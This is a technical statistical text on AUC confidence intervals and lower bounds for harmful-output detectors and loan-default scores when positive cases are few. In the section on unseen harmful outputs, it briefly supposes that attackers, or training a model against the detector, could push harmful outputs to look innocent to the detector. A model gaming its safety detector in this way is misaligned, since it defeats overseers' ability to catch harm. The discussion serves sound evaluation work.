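| 15 | 92 | 88 | 90 | 87 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 90 |
| 30 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 92 |
| 40 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 88 |
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

A third method, which smoothed the scores before bootstrapping, gave nearly the same results as the ordinary bootstrap.

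With only 100 repetitions, the counts are uncertain. If an interval's true coverage is 95%, the simulated coverage has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.022, or about two samples in 100. A count of 88 or lower would then occur about 0.4% of the time, so the shortfall at five defaulters is almost certainly real. Its size is less clear, because 88 hits are compatible with a true coverage from 80% to 93%. The 95 hits at 20 defaulters are also compatible with a range of values, including coverage as low as 89%. The dip at 40 defaulters in the graded simulation is probably chance, as Tasche also suspected.

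Tasche also counted how often each interval contained 0.5, the AUC of a useless score. For continuous scores, the normal interval contained 0.5 in 47 of 100 samples with five defaulters, 27 with ten, 10 with twenty and none with twenty-five. So with five defaulters, a bank would fail almost half the time to show that this moderately good score was better than chance.

With five defaulters, the bootstrap interval contained 0.5 in only 38 samples, while the exact Mann-Whitney test, which keeps its false positive rate at 5% or less, failed to detect any discrimination in 57. The bootstrap ruled out chance more often because its intervals were too short. With 17 grades, also with five defaulters, the counts were 51 for the normal interval, 42 for the bootstrap and 63 for the exact test.

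These results led Tasche to revise the 50-default rule. He recommended the normal interval over the bootstrap for samples with fewer than 20 defaulters, and wrote that it works reasonably well with ten, though not necessarily with five. In the paper's conclusion he is more cautious, writing that even the normal interval does not perform very well with ten or fewer. The cautious wording fits the table better, since only 87 of 100 intervals contained the true AUC at ten defaulters, which is also well below 95.

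### Why the intervals are too short

Much of the shortfall comes from the multiplier 1.96, which is correct only if the tester knows the standard error exactly. With five positives, the tester has to estimate the standard error from five placement values. When these values happen to lie close together, the interval is too short.

Student's t distribution gives the size of this effect for the average of independent normal values. An interval of ±1.96 estimated standard errors contains the true mean 87.8% of the time with 5 values, 91.8% with 10, 93.5% with 20 and 94.4% with 50. Reaching 95% would require replacing 1.96 with 2.78, 2.26, 2.09 and 2.01 respectively. Placement values are not normal, but Tasche's count of 88 with five defaulters almost exactly matches the 87.8% calculated for five normal values.

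The bootstrap also treats the observed positives as if they were the whole population. With five positives, it therefore divides the sum of squared deviations by 5, where an unbiased estimate would divide by 4, and this makes its standard error about 11% too small. Including this error in the t calculation lowers the predicted coverage from 87.8% to 84.6%, compared with Tasche's count of 82.

There are also only 126 different ways to resample five cases, because the order of the draws does not matter, only how many times each case appears. For n different cases, the number of possible resamples is the binomial coefficient (2n − 1 choose n), which rises to 462 for n = 6. Tasche checked how many different resamples appear in a set of 1,000.

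| Cases in the original sample | Possible resamples | Different resamples in 1,000 draws, no ties | Different resamples in 1,000 draws, one tied pair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 126 | 117 | 52 |
| 6 | 462 | 323 | 160 |
| 7 | 1,716 | 620 | 390 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 983 | 958 |

Drawing a million resamples from five positives would only repeat the same 126 combinations. Resampling the negatives adds variety, but negatives contribute little to the uncertainty when they are plentiful. The small number of combinations cannot fully explain the bootstrap's misses. With 15 defaulters, almost every resample is different, yet Tasche's bootstrap still had only 88 hits, while the normal interval had 92. Tasche called this result slightly astonishing.

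The type of bootstrap may explain some of it. Tasche used the "basic" interval, which mirrors the resampled values around the original estimate. In the example with five harmful outputs, the estimate is 0.93, and the middle 95% of resampled AUCs (the percentile interval) runs from about 0.81 to 1.00. The basic interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.05, so it includes impossible values above 1 and excludes low values that are still plausible.

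André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared bootstrap intervals on a much larger scale in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They fitted smooth distributions to the outputs of 19 models on 12 image-classification tasks, then generated thousands of samples from each distribution. The basic interval was the least reliable in most settings, and the percentile interval was the most robust. For AUC in small samples, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness, had better coverage than the percentile interval. So Tasche's preference for the normal interval over the bootstrap holds for the basic interval but may not extend to the percentile and BCa intervals.

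The study by André and colleagues does not establish that a percentile or BCa interval works with five positives. Typical coverage for AUC reached 92.5% at about 25 cases, but those cases include both classes. Coverage failures in classification mostly involved imbalanced test sets. When the study calculated percentile intervals for accuracy from 50 cases, severe undercoverage occurred only with imbalanced datasets.

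### Detectors with an AUC near 0.95

Tasche's AUC of 0.716 is low for a detector of harmful outputs. When the AUC is near 0.95, the estimates are skewed, which makes a symmetric interval less reliable. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, tested this by simulating normally distributed scores, with 10,000 samples per setting for most methods. At an AUC of 0.9 with 20 positives and 20 negatives, coverage was 89% for the plain Mann-Whitney interval, which is the same as DeLong's, and 88% for Bamber's. Coverage was only 90% for an interval derived by assuming normal scores, even though the scores were normal. The symmetric intervals reached about 95% only when the AUC was 0.7 and there were 100 cases in each class.

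The logit version of the Mann-Whitney interval performed best, with coverage between 95% and 96% when the classes were equal in size. Kottas and colleagues also tested samples with nine negatives per positive, containing 4, 10 or 20 positives. In those samples, the logit interval's typical coverage fell slightly below 95%.

At a ratio of one to nine, the typical coverage of their own proposal, the modified Wald interval, fell to 76%, or 78% with a continuity correction. This interval estimates the variance as A(1 − A)/(0.75N − 1), where A is the AUC and N is the total number of cases. The formula assumes classes of equal size, so it treats each of the many negatives as if it were as informative as a positive. For the detector tested on 5 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs, it would give an interval of 0.911 to 0.948, while DeLong's symmetric interval starts at 0.816.

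Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, also found that DeLong's interval on the logit scale had coverage close to 95%. They tested AUCs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with total sample sizes as small as 63 and at most two negatives per positive.

The two studies got different results when one class had more variable scores than the other. Shu and Zou found good coverage when the negatives' standard deviation was twice that of the positives. Kottas and colleagues found that the logit interval's typical coverage dropped to 89% when the positives were less variable, and fell well below 95% when they were more variable. Shu and Zou's result is easier to reconcile with the theory, because DeLong's method estimates each class's variance separately and does not require them to be equal. But they did not test positives that are more variable than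 negatives, which is the pattern to expect if a detector gives some harmful outputs high scores and others scores only slightly above those of harmless outputs.

Suppose that 90% of harmful outputs are easy to detect and outrank 99% of benign ones, while the other 10% are hard and outrank only 60%. The true AUC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951. If the test contains no hard outputs, the estimated AUC is 0.99 and the placement values hardly vary, so DeLong's interval is very short and excludes 0.951. A test with five harmful outputs has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing no hard ones. Assuming unlimited benign outputs, each interval's coverage can be calculated from the binomial distribution of the number of hard outputs.

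| Harmful outputs tested | Chance that none is hard | DeLong, symmetric | DeLong, logit scale | Hanley-McNeil, exponential shortcut |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 59% | 40% | 40% | over 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 64% | over 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 84% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 88% | 94% | 97% |

Neither the logit scale, a t multiplier, nor a bootstrap can help when the sample contains no sign of the hard cases, because all three rely on the variation among the observed positives. The exponential shortcut does much better with five or ten positives because it calculates the variance from the AUC alone. An estimate of 0.99 from five positives has a standard error of 0.031, so the interval extends down to 0.93. But the shortcut's intervals are much too wide when the scores are normally distributed and negatives are plentiful.

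This example is deliberately harsh, but a tester could not rule it out from a sample of five easy outputs. The logit interval's good results all come from smooth, normal score distributions, where a few positives represent the rest better.

*A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* (Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, 2025) gives a newer alternative to the logit interval by adapting the Wilson interval for proportions to the AUC. The method is equivalent to finding how many independent pairs would give the same variance, then using that number as the sample size in Wilson's formula. In the example, an AUC of 0.9296 with Bamber's variance corresponds to about 19.5 pairs, and the interval runs from 0.734 to 0.984. DeLong's logit interval is slightly wider, at 0.699 to 0.987.

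The new interval always stays between 0 and 1. Schüürhuis and colleagues found that it has satisfactory coverage over a wider range of AUCs than the Brunner-Munzel interval, which combines DeLong's standard error with a t multiplier. They did not test groups smaller than 15 because their method relies on a large-sample approximation, so the interval's coverage with five or ten positives is unknown.

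### The number of positives or their share

A typical test contains few harmful outputs, and harmful outputs are also a tiny share of all outputs. It matters which of these makes a detector's estimated AUC unreliable, because if the low share did, the estimate would be unreliable even with thousands of confirmed positives.

*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) separates the effect of the number of events from the effect of their rate. The study used health records with 149 predictors and varied the size of the datasets used to train and evaluate prediction models. The outcome, a suicide attempt, occurred in 0.92% of the original records. The bias and variability of the AUC and the coverage of its intervals all depended on the number of events, not their rate. Minus (2023), in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, reached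 the same conclusion for bootstrap intervals.

The variance decomposition gives the same answer, because when negatives are plentiful, the variance depends almost entirely on the number of positives. This also explains why André and colleagues saw failures in imbalanced datasets. With the total fixed at 50 cases, a more uneven split leaves fewer cases in the smaller class.

The health-records study reported almost no bias with 1,000 events, but that number is not a minimum for testing a finished detector. A small dataset also makes training a prediction model less stable, while a detector under test is already fixed. Its estimated AUC is unbiased with any number of independent positives. With only five positives, the estimate has a large variance that is hard to estimate.

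In the same study, the event rate did affect positive predictive value (the proportion of flagged cases that are real events), even in large samples.

### Which interval to use with 5, 10, 20 and 50 positives

With 50 independent positives and many more negatives, DeLong's interval on the logit scale is a sound default. It does well in the simulations with normal scores, and it contains the true AUC 94% of the time even in the example with hidden hard cases. The symmetric version is adequate for an AUC around 0.7 but too short near 0.95.

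The logit interval is still the best-supported choice with 20 positives. Its coverage should be close to 95% if the detector's performance varies smoothly from one harmful output to the next. If the detector does badly on a kind of harm that makes up a tenth of cases, coverage could be nearer 85%. The Hanley-McNeil shortcut is a useful check. If it gives a much lower limit than the logit interval does, the result depends heavily on how similar the observed positives happen to be.

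With ten positives, 1.96 is clearly too small a multiplier. A cautious tester could use 2.26 on the logit scale, calculate the shortcut interval as well, and report the lower of the two lower limits. Each step is well justified, but none of these studies tested the combination, so its coverage may not be exactly 95%.

With five positives, the same approach uses a multiplier of 2.78. In the example it gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.99, which barely excludes chance. That width is reasonable, because five outputs can establish little when one of them ranks below 300 benign ones. If the testers had missed that output, the logit interval with the t multiplier for four positives would start at 0.88 and the shortcut interval at 0.91. Both would still contain 0.93, unlike DeLong's standard intervals. Listing every placement value is also worthwhile with so few cases, because it takes little space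 and lets a reader see whether one value determines the result.

A developer who needs the confidence interval's lower limit to exceed a certain value can calculate in advance how many positives to find. Shu and Zou give the example of a diagnostic test with a true AUC of 0.92 whose lower limit should exceed 0.80. An 80% chance of exceeding it requires 36 patients with the disease and 57 without it, and a 90% chance requires 48 and 77.

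Negatives are much easier to collect for a detector of harmful outputs. With 200 benign outputs for each harmful one, Shu and Zou's formula requires 20 positives for an 80% chance of success and 27 for a 90% chance. With ten positives the chance would be about 50%, and with five about 30%. The formula relies on the same approximations that become doubtful with so few cases, and it also assumes normally distributed scores and independent positives.

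## When every known harmful output is ranked first

Suppose a detector ranks all five known harmful outputs above all 1,000 benign ones. Its estimated AUC is 1, and the standard formulas give a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 1. That interval is far too narrow, because five cases are too few to establish that the detector never misorders a pair. An argument based on independent pairs gives a lower limit without any assumption about the scores. With five positives, that limit is only 0.55.

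### Why the usual intervals have no width

The usual methods estimate uncertainty from the differences among the observed cases. With a perfect ranking, there are none.

- **Hanley-McNeil:** When A = 1, A(1 − A) is zero, and Q1 and Q2 both equal 1, whether they come from the data or from the exponential shortcut. Every term in the variance is then zero.
- **DeLong:** All five placement values are 1, and all five harmful outputs outrank each benign one. Both sample variances are zero.
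- **Bootstrap:** Every resample draws its positives from outputs that outrank every negative, so every recomputed AUC is 1.
- **Logit scale:** The logit of 1 is infinite, so the interval is undefined.

The small-sample corrections don't help either. A larger t multiplier still multiplies a standard error of zero. The Wilson-style interval of Schüürhuis and colleagues uses the ratio of the estimated variance to its largest possible value, and that ratio becomes 0/0. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, proved that Bamber's unbiased estimate can never exceed Â(1 − Â)/(k − 1), where Â is the estimated AUC and k is the size of the smaller class. This bound is zero when Â = 1, so the estimate is zero for every perfectly ranked sample, however small.

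The R package pROC displays a warning in this situation. Its manual page, Debian's *ci.Rd*, calls the DeLong and bootstrap results misleading because the true variance is not zero.

Some analysts replace a zero variance estimate with a small positive number. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) sets a minimum variance of 1/(m²n²), which corresponds to changing the order of one pair. This keeps the test statistic defined, as intended, but does not produce a sensible interval. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error would be 0.0002 and the lower limit 0.9996.

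*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) measures the variance around a hypothesized AUC instead of the estimated one. This avoids a variance of zero, but the test statistic for five perfectly ranked positives is about 2.0 whatever the hypothesized AUC. The test would therefore reject every AUC below 1 with a multiplier of 1.96 and none with the t multiplier of 2.78.

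Collecting more benign outputs does not solve the problem. Stoker (1954) noted in *An Upper Bound for the Deviation* that the Mann-Whitney statistic does not approach a normal distribution if only one of the two samples grows.

### Ten safe runs against ten unsafe runs

Zero-width intervals also appear in published AI safety work. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tests SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of language models without a labelled benchmark. An auditor model questions the model under test, and a judge model grades the conversations. Each run covers eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios and produces a score from 0 to 100.

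To check the tool, Gautam and colleagues compared 10 runs of a safe model with 10 runs of an "abliterated" version, whose refusal behaviour had been removed. They repeated the comparison for three model sizes and four combinations of judge and auditor. In 5 of the 12 comparisons, every safe run scored higher than every abliterated run, and the 95% bootstrap interval was 1.000 to 1.000. In another two, a single tie among the 100 pairs lowered the AUC to 0.995 and widened the interval to 0.970 to 1.000. The interval would also have been 1.000 to 1.000 with only two runs of each model, if both safe runs had scored higher than both abliterated runs.

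The comparison was meant only to show that the score responds to a known difference in safety. Gautam and colleagues say explicitly that it does not prove that the score measures real-world safety in Norwegian public services. The evidence that the score responds to the known difference is strong. If the two versions had the same distribution of scores, the chance that 10 independent runs of each would separate perfectly in this direction would be 1 in 184,756. The runs also differ from rare harmful outputs because the researchers could generate as many as their budget allowed.

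The printed interval is still wrong as an interval for the AUC. Even if the reruns are independent, perfect ordering of ten runs on each side justifies only a two-sided 95% interval of 0.69 to 1, unless we make assumptions about the scores. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the one-sided 95% lower bound would be about 0.90.

### A lower bound from separate pairs

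The assumption-free limit comes from pairs that share no outputs. Let θ be the true AUC, and suppose there are at least as many negatives as positives.

1. Pair each of the m positives with a different negative, ignoring the scores. This gives m independent pairs.
2. In each pair, the positive scores strictly higher with probability at most θ. The probability is exactly θ if ties are impossible.
3. The chance that all m pairs are in the right order is therefore at most θ^m.
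4. A perfect ranking of the whole test set requires all m of these pairs to be in the right order, so its probability is also at most θ^m.
5. If θ^m is below 0.05, a perfect ranking would have been a less than 5% event. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value at which θ^m = 0.05, which is 0.05^(1/m).

A two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its lower limit is 0.025^(1/m) and its upper limit is 1. A tester who would have reported a two-sided interval for any other result should also report one for a perfect result.

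| Positives, all ranked above every negative | One-sided 95% lower bound | Lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For larger samples, the one-sided bound is roughly 1 − 3/m. It takes 29 perfectly ranked positives to support an AUC of 0.90, 59 to support 0.95 and 299 to support 0.99.

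The number of benign outputs does not appear in the formula, and without further assumptions no method can use them to raise the bound. Suppose a share θ of harmful outputs rank above every benign output and the rest rank below every benign output. The AUC is then θ, and five random harmful outputs all come from the top group with probability θ⁵, whether the tester has a thousand benign outputs or a million. With an AUC of 0.93, such a detector would rank all five above every benign output 70% of the time.

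It is easy to count too many independent trials, which makes the lower limit too high. In *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval* (2009), Marchenko, a StataCorp employee, answered a user whose test had an AUC of 1 on 47 cases, 15 of them positive. Stata's *roctab* command had a bug that gave an interval of 0.00023 to 0.05006 for a different dataset with an AUC of 1. Marchenko suggested temporarily using an exact binomial interval with 47 successes in 47 trials, which gives a lower limit of 0.92. But 15 positives can form only 15 separate positive-negative pairs, and with 15 trials the lower limit is 0.025^(1/15), or 0.78.

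Other assumption-free bounds also cover imperfect rankings, but they are looser. *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2004) gives one that relates the true AUC to the estimate from an independent test set. A standard bound of this type uses the fact that, with m positives and n negatives, replacing one positive can change the estimate by at most 1/m, and replacing one negative by at most 1/n. For five perfectly ranked positives and 1,000 negatives, it gives a one-sided lower bound of 0.45.

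### The largest possible variance

Another approach is to ask how large the variance could be for a given AUC. Placement values lie between 0 and 1 and average A, so their variance cannot exceed A(1 − A). It reaches this maximum when every placement value is either 0 or 1, as in the detector that ranks some harmful outputs first and the others last. The largest possible variance of the estimated AUC is therefore

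A(1 − A)/min(m, n).

In *Bounds for the Variance of the Mann-Whitney Statistic*, Birnbaum and Klose (1957) credit the bounds for arbitrary distributions to earlier work by David van Dantzig. For the detector with five positives and an estimated AUC of 0.9296, the maximum standard error is √(0.0654/5) = 0.114, compared with 0.058 from DeLong's formula and 0.079 from the Hanley-McNeil shortcut.

Hanley and McNeil chose the exponential model partly because it seemed conservative, but it does not give the largest possible variance. Brunner and Konietschke criticize the shortcut for this reason. The hidden hard cases in the previous section would have to rank even lower for the variance to reach its maximum.

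In *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, Cortes and Mohri considered intervals based on the maximum variance too loose to be of much practical use. Their alternative starts from the classifier's error rate and gives equal weight to every ranking with the same number of errors. This approach makes little sense for rare harms, because a low error rate is almost no evidence that a detector ranks the harmful outputs correctly. For example, a detector that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.5% on a test with 5 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs.

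The maximum variance is also zero if the tester calculates it from the estimated AUC of 1. The tester has to use the unknown true AUC instead and find the lowest value that is within 1.645 standard errors of 1. For m positives, that value is m/(m + 2.71), which is 0.65 for five positives. This is higher than the 0.55 from separate pairs because it relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate with so few cases. For example, if 60% of harmful outputs rank first and 40% rank last, the true AUC is 0.60, but a sample of five is perfectly ranked 7.8% of the time. The bound of 0.65 is too high in each of those samples, so its error rate exceeds 5%. The exact bound of 0.55 is below the true AUC and therefore correct.

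### Rejecting chance is easier than bounding the AUC

When a detector ranks five harmful outputs above 1,000 benign ones, it produces one of about 8.5 trillion possible placements of the harmful outputs among the 1,005 positions. Only this one puts them all first, so the two-sided p-value of the exact Mann-Whitney test is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Yet the two-sided 95% interval for the AUC starts at 0.48, so it includes 0.5.

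The p-value and the interval are consistent because the p-value tests a narrower hypothesis than an AUC of 0.5. It is calculated by assuming that harmful and benign outputs have the same distribution of scores, which makes every ordering equally likely. The result rules out that assumption, but the AUC can be 0.5 even when the distributions differ. For example, if half of all harmful outputs rank above every benign one and half rank below, the AUC is 0.5, and the probability that five random harmful outputs all come from the top half is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. That is too high for a two-sided 95% interval to exclude 0.5. With six harmful outputs, the probability would be 1.6% and the interval would start at 0.54.

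In this half-and-half population, the usual large-sample Mann-Whitney test is badly misleading about the AUC. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, it rejects at the 5% level whenever at least four positives come from the same half. This happens in 12 of 32 samples (37.5%), although the true AUC is exactly 0.5.

Textbooks usually state the test's null hypothesis as equal distributions, but Grendár argues that the correct one is an AUC of 0.5. He drew 1,000 values from each of two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Although the distributions are very different, the estimated AUC averaged 0.500 over 10,000 repetitions. He also cites van Dantzig's 1951 proof that, at sufficiently small significance levels, the test reliably detects a difference in large samples only if the AUC differs from 0.5.

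That proof describes what happens as both samples grow, and it does not make the ordinary p-value valid for testing the hypothesis that the AUC is 0.5. In Grendár's simulation, the standard deviation of the estimated AUC was 0.0155, while the ordinary test assumes 0.0129 for samples of that size. A test at the 5% level would therefore reject the hypothesis about 10% of the time. A developer can use the p-value to show that the detector's scores are related to harm, but needs a confidence bound to make a claim about the AUC.

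### How badly could the unseen harmful outputs rank?

The half-first, half-last pattern is unlikely to arise by accident. A detector trained on known kinds of harm may miss an unfamiliar kind completely, but it would then tend to score those outputs much like benign ones. They would be scattered among the benign outputs, with an average placement value of about 0.5, rather than all ranked last.

For harmful outputs to rank systematically lower than benign ones, something has to push their scores down. An attacker might do this deliberately by rewriting a prompt until the detector gives the harmful answer a very low score. A developer might train the model against the detector and teach the model to produce harmful outputs that look especially innocent. A misleading pattern in the detector's training data could also lower the scores. If most of the harmful examples were long technical answers,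 the detector might give a very low score to a short, reassuring reply that encourages someone in crisis to avoid getting help.

Suppose that benign outputs are plentiful and a share q of all harmful outputs rank above essentially every benign one. The ROC curve then starts at height q. Five harmful outputs all come from this share with probability q⁵, so a perfect result is consistent with q as low as 0.55 at the one-sided 95% confidence level. The AUC also depends on the shape of the rest of the curve.

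- If the other harmful outputs all rank last, the curve stays flat at q until the far right. The area is q.
- If the curve never falls below the diagonal, the smallest possible area is (1 + q²)/2. This condition means that at every threshold, the detector flags at least as large a share of harmful outputs as of benign ones. Birnbaum and Klose derived separate variance bounds for distributions ordered in this way.
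- If the other harmful outputs are scattered at random among the benign ones, the curve is a straight line from height q to the top right corner. The area is (1 + q)/2. This is also the smallest possible area if a higher score always means that harm is more likely.

The table gives the one-sided 95% lower bound under each condition, and adds Hanley and McNeil's exponential model with 1,000 negatives.

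| What the tester assumes | 5 positives | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing about the scores | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ROC curve never below the diagonal | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Higher score always means harm is more likely | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Exponential scores, positives with the long tail | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A full model of the scores raises the bound much more than the weaker conditions do. With five positives, the bound is 0.989 under two normal distributions of equal spread and 0.998 under an exponential model in which the negatives have the long tail. These models make the negatives informative. If five harmful outputs all score above the highest of 1,000 benign outputs, two normal distributions of equal spread must be far apart, so few harmful outputs can rank low.

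Smoothness alone does not justify such a high bound. If the positives can be much more variable than the negatives, two perfectly smooth normal distributions can come arbitrarily close to a pattern where some harmful outputs rank first and the rest rank last. The bound then falls back to 0.55. The five positives' scores give only a rough estimate of their variability. Even if the positives are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

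For a detector that nobody is trying to evade, 0.77 is a reasonable lower bound after five perfectly ranked positives. It allows for up to 45% of harmful outputs being unrecognizable to the detector. If attackers can adapt to the detector, or if the model's training has rewarded low detector scores, 0.55 is a safer bound. A developer who reports 0.92 or 0.99 should state which score model the figure assumes, since five positives are too few to test that model.

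## What correlated loan defaults do to AUC

Every interval and bound so far assumes that the positives are independent draws. But loan defaults cluster, because a recession causes many borrowers to default at once. Whether this makes an AUC interval unreliable depends more on how the recession affects the defaulters' scores than on how many defaults it causes.

### Two meanings of "independent defaults"

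The phrase "independent defaults" combines two claims:

- No common shock drives the number of defaults. If 1,000 borrowers each default with a probability of 1% and nothing links them, the yearly total lies between 4 and 17 in about 98% of years.
- Once we know who defaulted, the defaulters' scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

AUC intervals need only the claim about scores. Their formulas take the number of positives as given and estimate how much the placement values vary. A recession that doubles the number of defaults just adds positives, provided the extra defaulters' scores are distributed as usual.

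Blöchlinger's *Validation of Default Probabilities* proves that defaulters' scores can be independent even when defaults are strongly correlated. The proof assumes that a shock multiplies each borrower's default probability by a factor that may vary between borrowers but is unrelated to their scores. The probability that several borrowers all default with particular scores then contains the same product of factors as the probability that they all default. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the factors and leaves the scores independent.

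### The one-factor model

The usual model of correlated defaults has a single shared source of risk. In the version that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses to study validation tests, the value of borrower i's assets at the end of the year is

R = √ρ × X + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

X is the state of the economy, the same for everyone, and ε is the borrower's own luck. Both are independent standard normal variables. The asset correlation ρ sets how much the economy matters. A borrower with a long-run default probability p defaults if R falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Once the economy has taken the value x, only ε is still random, and the default probability becomes

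p(x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × x)/√(1 − ρ)).

Borrowers default independently once x is fixed, but their defaults are correlated when x varies from year to year, because all borrowers share the same x in any one year. With p = 1% and ρ = 10%, the default probability is 0.7% in an average year (x = 0), 3.7% in a very bad one (x = −2) and 0.09% in a very good one (x = 2).

Correlation between defaults strongly affects tests of calibration, which check whether predicted default probabilities match the default rates that follow. Suppose a bank predicts a 1% default rate for 1,000 loans. At the 1% significance level, a test that assumes independence rejects the prediction if at least 19 borrowers default. The Basel Committee calculates that the threshold should be 49 defaults if ρ is 10%, and 77 if ρ is 20%.

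### A shock to every borrower

In the same model, a common shock has little effect on the ranking. In one example, 500 borrowers have a long-run default probability of 1% and 500 have 5%, the score distinguishes only these two grades, and ρ is 10%.

| State of the economy | Expected defaults, safer grade | Expected defaults, riskier grade | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very good (x = 2) | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.70 |
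| Average (x = 0) | 3.5 | 20.7 | 0.68 |
| Very bad (x = −2) | 18.5 | 71.5 | 0.66 |

The number of defaults rises twentyfold from the best year to the worst, while the AUC falls by 0.04. That fall is about one standard error for an AUC estimated from the 24 defaults of an average year. The AUC falls because, in the model, a bad year raises small default probabilities by a larger factor than large ones, so a larger share of the defaulters come from the safer grade.

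Blöchlinger analyses the same two grades with a shock that multiplies both default probabilities by the same factor. The AUC then moves slightly the other way, from 0.669 when defaults halve to 0.677 when they double. The riskier grade always contains five-sixths of the defaulters, but in a bad year it loses a larger share of its non-defaulters than the safer grade does. The area under the cumulative accuracy profile, which compares defaulters with all borrowers, is 0.667 in every state of the economy.

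The shift is smaller still in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026), which studies how to monitor mortgage models. Xu uses a logistic model in which a common shock changes only the intercept. When events are rare, changing the intercept multiplies every loan's probability by nearly the same factor, which cancels out of the distribution of scores among the events. In a calculation with 200,000 loans, Xu moved the intercept from −1.22 to 0.51, multiplying every loan's odds by 5.6, and the attainable AUC changed by 0.0034. The events were early repayments, not defaults, but the calculation depends only on the logistic model and the distribution of scores.

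Actual defaults show a similar contrast. Blöchlinger tested Standard & Poor's ratings of non-financial companies. The table shows the yearly results converted to AUCs.

| Year | Defaults | Default rate | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2001 | 48 | 4.09% | 0.919 | 0.018 |
| 2002 | 38 | 3.04% | 0.899 | 0.019 |
| 2003 | 25 | 1.89% | 0.935 | 0.024 |
| 2004 | 14 | 0.93% | 0.937 | 0.033 |
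| 2005 | 11 | 0.69% | 0.924 | 0.038 |
| 2006 | 6 | 0.37% | 0.933 | 0.052 |
| 2007 | 5 | 0.30% | 0.990 | 0.057 |
| 2008 | 23 | 1.48% | 0.910 | 0.027 |
| 2009 | 44 | 2.88% | 0.940 | 0.019 |
| 2010 | 14 | 0.98% | 0.985 | 0.033 |

The highest default rate is more than 13 times the lowest. Whether the test rejects the predicted probabilities depends on how it treats correlation. For 2001, the ratings implied a default rate of 2.29%, but the actual rate was 4.09%. If defaults were independent, that would be 4.1 standard errors too high, and the test would reject the prediction. With an asset correlation of 6%, the p-value is 22%. Over all ten years, the gap between the predicted and actual default rates shrinks from 4.7 standard errors to 1.4 when the test allows for correlation. Blöchlinger's ranking statistics do not include the asset correlation, so they stay the same.

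Correlation can still make AUC inference less reliable indirectly, by producing more years with very few defaults. Blöchlinger simulated single years with 1,000 borrowers, an average of 20 defaults and an asset correlation of 20%. When two equally good scores were compared at the 5% level, the test gave a false positive more than 10% of the time, probably because the normal approximation fails in years with only a handful of defaults. With several years of data, the error rate was close to 5%.

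### A shock to one sector

Blöchlinger's proof does not apply when exposure to the shock is related to the score. It may not apply to a slump in one industry, because a score may work well for some industries and poorly for others.

Suppose a bank lends to manufacturers and property developers and scores both from their accounts. Manufacturers' accounts show trouble early, so manufacturers that default have an average placement value of 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Developers' accounts show less, so developers that default have an average of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Non-defaulters are plentiful and their scores do not change. The AUC is then the average of 0.95 and 0.65, weighted by each sector's share of the defaults. The last column shows the 95% interval the bank would report if its estimate happened to equal the year's true AUC.

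| Year | Manufacturers defaulting | Developers defaulting | AUC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.049 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Recession, both double | 20 | 20 | 0.800 | 0.034 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Property slump | 10 | 30 | 0.725 | 0.035 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| Manufacturing slump | 30 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.029 | 0.82 to 0.93 |

The three bad years all have 40 defaults. A recession that hits both sectors equally leaves the AUC at 0.80 and makes the estimate more precise. The property slump lowers the AUC by 0.075, although the score works as well as before within each sector. Neither slump's confidence interval contains 0.80. If the score had ranked defaulters equally well in both sectors, a change in the mix of defaults between them would not have affected the AUC.

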